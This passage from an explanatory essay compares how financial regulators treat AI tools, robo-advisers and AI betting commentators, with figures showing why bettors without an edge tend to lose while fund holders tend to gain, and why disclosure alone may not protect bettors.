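Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It said this also applies to outside tools such as ChatGPT, including when staff use them without their managers' knowledge. That December, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission reminded registered firms that their obligations don't change when they use AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority relies largely on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and check that customers understand what they read.

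These rules apply to firms that regulators already supervise. A bank that puts a chatbot in its app is responsible for the chatbot's answers to customers, but the rules may not cover the same model on its developer's website.

In 2023, the SEC proposed making brokers and advisers eliminate certain conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, or neutralise the effects, instead of merely disclosing them. Critics argued that the proposal was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Their objection was reasonable, but the Schwab case shows the kind of problem the proposal was meant to address. A narrower rule for betting might forbid companies from letting an assistant's choice of bet depend on how much the company expects to earn from it.

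Regulators' warnings to the public can also be overconfident. The CFTC's *AI Won’t Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* warns about frauds such as Mirror Trading International, whose founder stole more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. But it also says that AI "can't predict the future or sudden market changes". Someone who has seen an AI make a few good forecasts may dismiss the whole warning. It would be more accurate, and harder to dismiss, to say that a good forecast often isn't good enough to beat the market price.

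### Where the comparison fails

A robo-adviser can help clients even if it has no forecasting skill. Shares have historically returned more than safe assets, as D'Acunto and colleagues note, so a client who holds a cheap, diversified fund can expect to gain over time. Betting offers no such return. If a betting commentator's forecasts are no better than the odds, its users lose the bookmaker's margin on average, even if it describes its uncertainty honestly.

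Over time, an overall loss therefore becomes more likely for someone who keeps betting on the contracts, while a gain becomes more likely for someone who holds the fund. The table compares the fund with a series of equal bets on contracts that cost 57 cents including the fee and have a 55% true chance of paying out. The fund grows by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The fund's figures are illustrative, with each year's growth independent of the others.

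| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead | Years in the fund | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 36% | 1 | 62% |
| 500 | 17% | 5 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 20 | 92% |

"Stay patient and ignore short-term losses" is good advice for the investor and terrible advice for this bettor.

Diversification doesn't help her either. One of these bets has an expected return of −3.5% and a standard deviation of about 87%, for a Sharpe ratio of −0.04. Spreading the same money over 46 matches cuts the standard deviation to about 13% but leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the loss becomes more predictable and the ratio falls to −0.27. If the true chance of winning were 60%, diversifying would raise the ratio from about 0.06 to 0.42, but she would first need good evidence that the commentator's forecasts are more accurate than the price.

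Disclosure also leaves investors and bettors with different options. Schwab clients who knew what the cash cost them could have moved to a cheaper service and still expected to make money. A bettor who knows about the margin can move to an exchange with lower fees, but if she has no edge, she would do better financially to stop betting. A robo-adviser that charges a percentage of assets can give honest advice and keep its client, whereas an exchange or sportsbook loses revenue each time its commentator talks someone out of a bet.

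Some people bet for fun and are willing to pay for it, as they would for a ticket to the match. For them, a statement that a bet costs about $3.50 per $100 works much like a price tag. It can't help someone who hopes to earn an income from betting, or who can't stop.

European regulators have already decided that disclosure wasn't enough for one similar product, the binary option, which pays a fixed sum if, say, a share price is above a certain level at a certain time, and nothing otherwise. ESMA temporarily banned firms from selling binary options to retail customers in 2018, and the FCA made its own ban permanent in 2019. ESMA's reasons included the negative expected return and a conflict of interest, since firms often gained when their customers lost. This conflict is weaker on exchanges such as Kalshi, but their customers as a group still lose money after fees.
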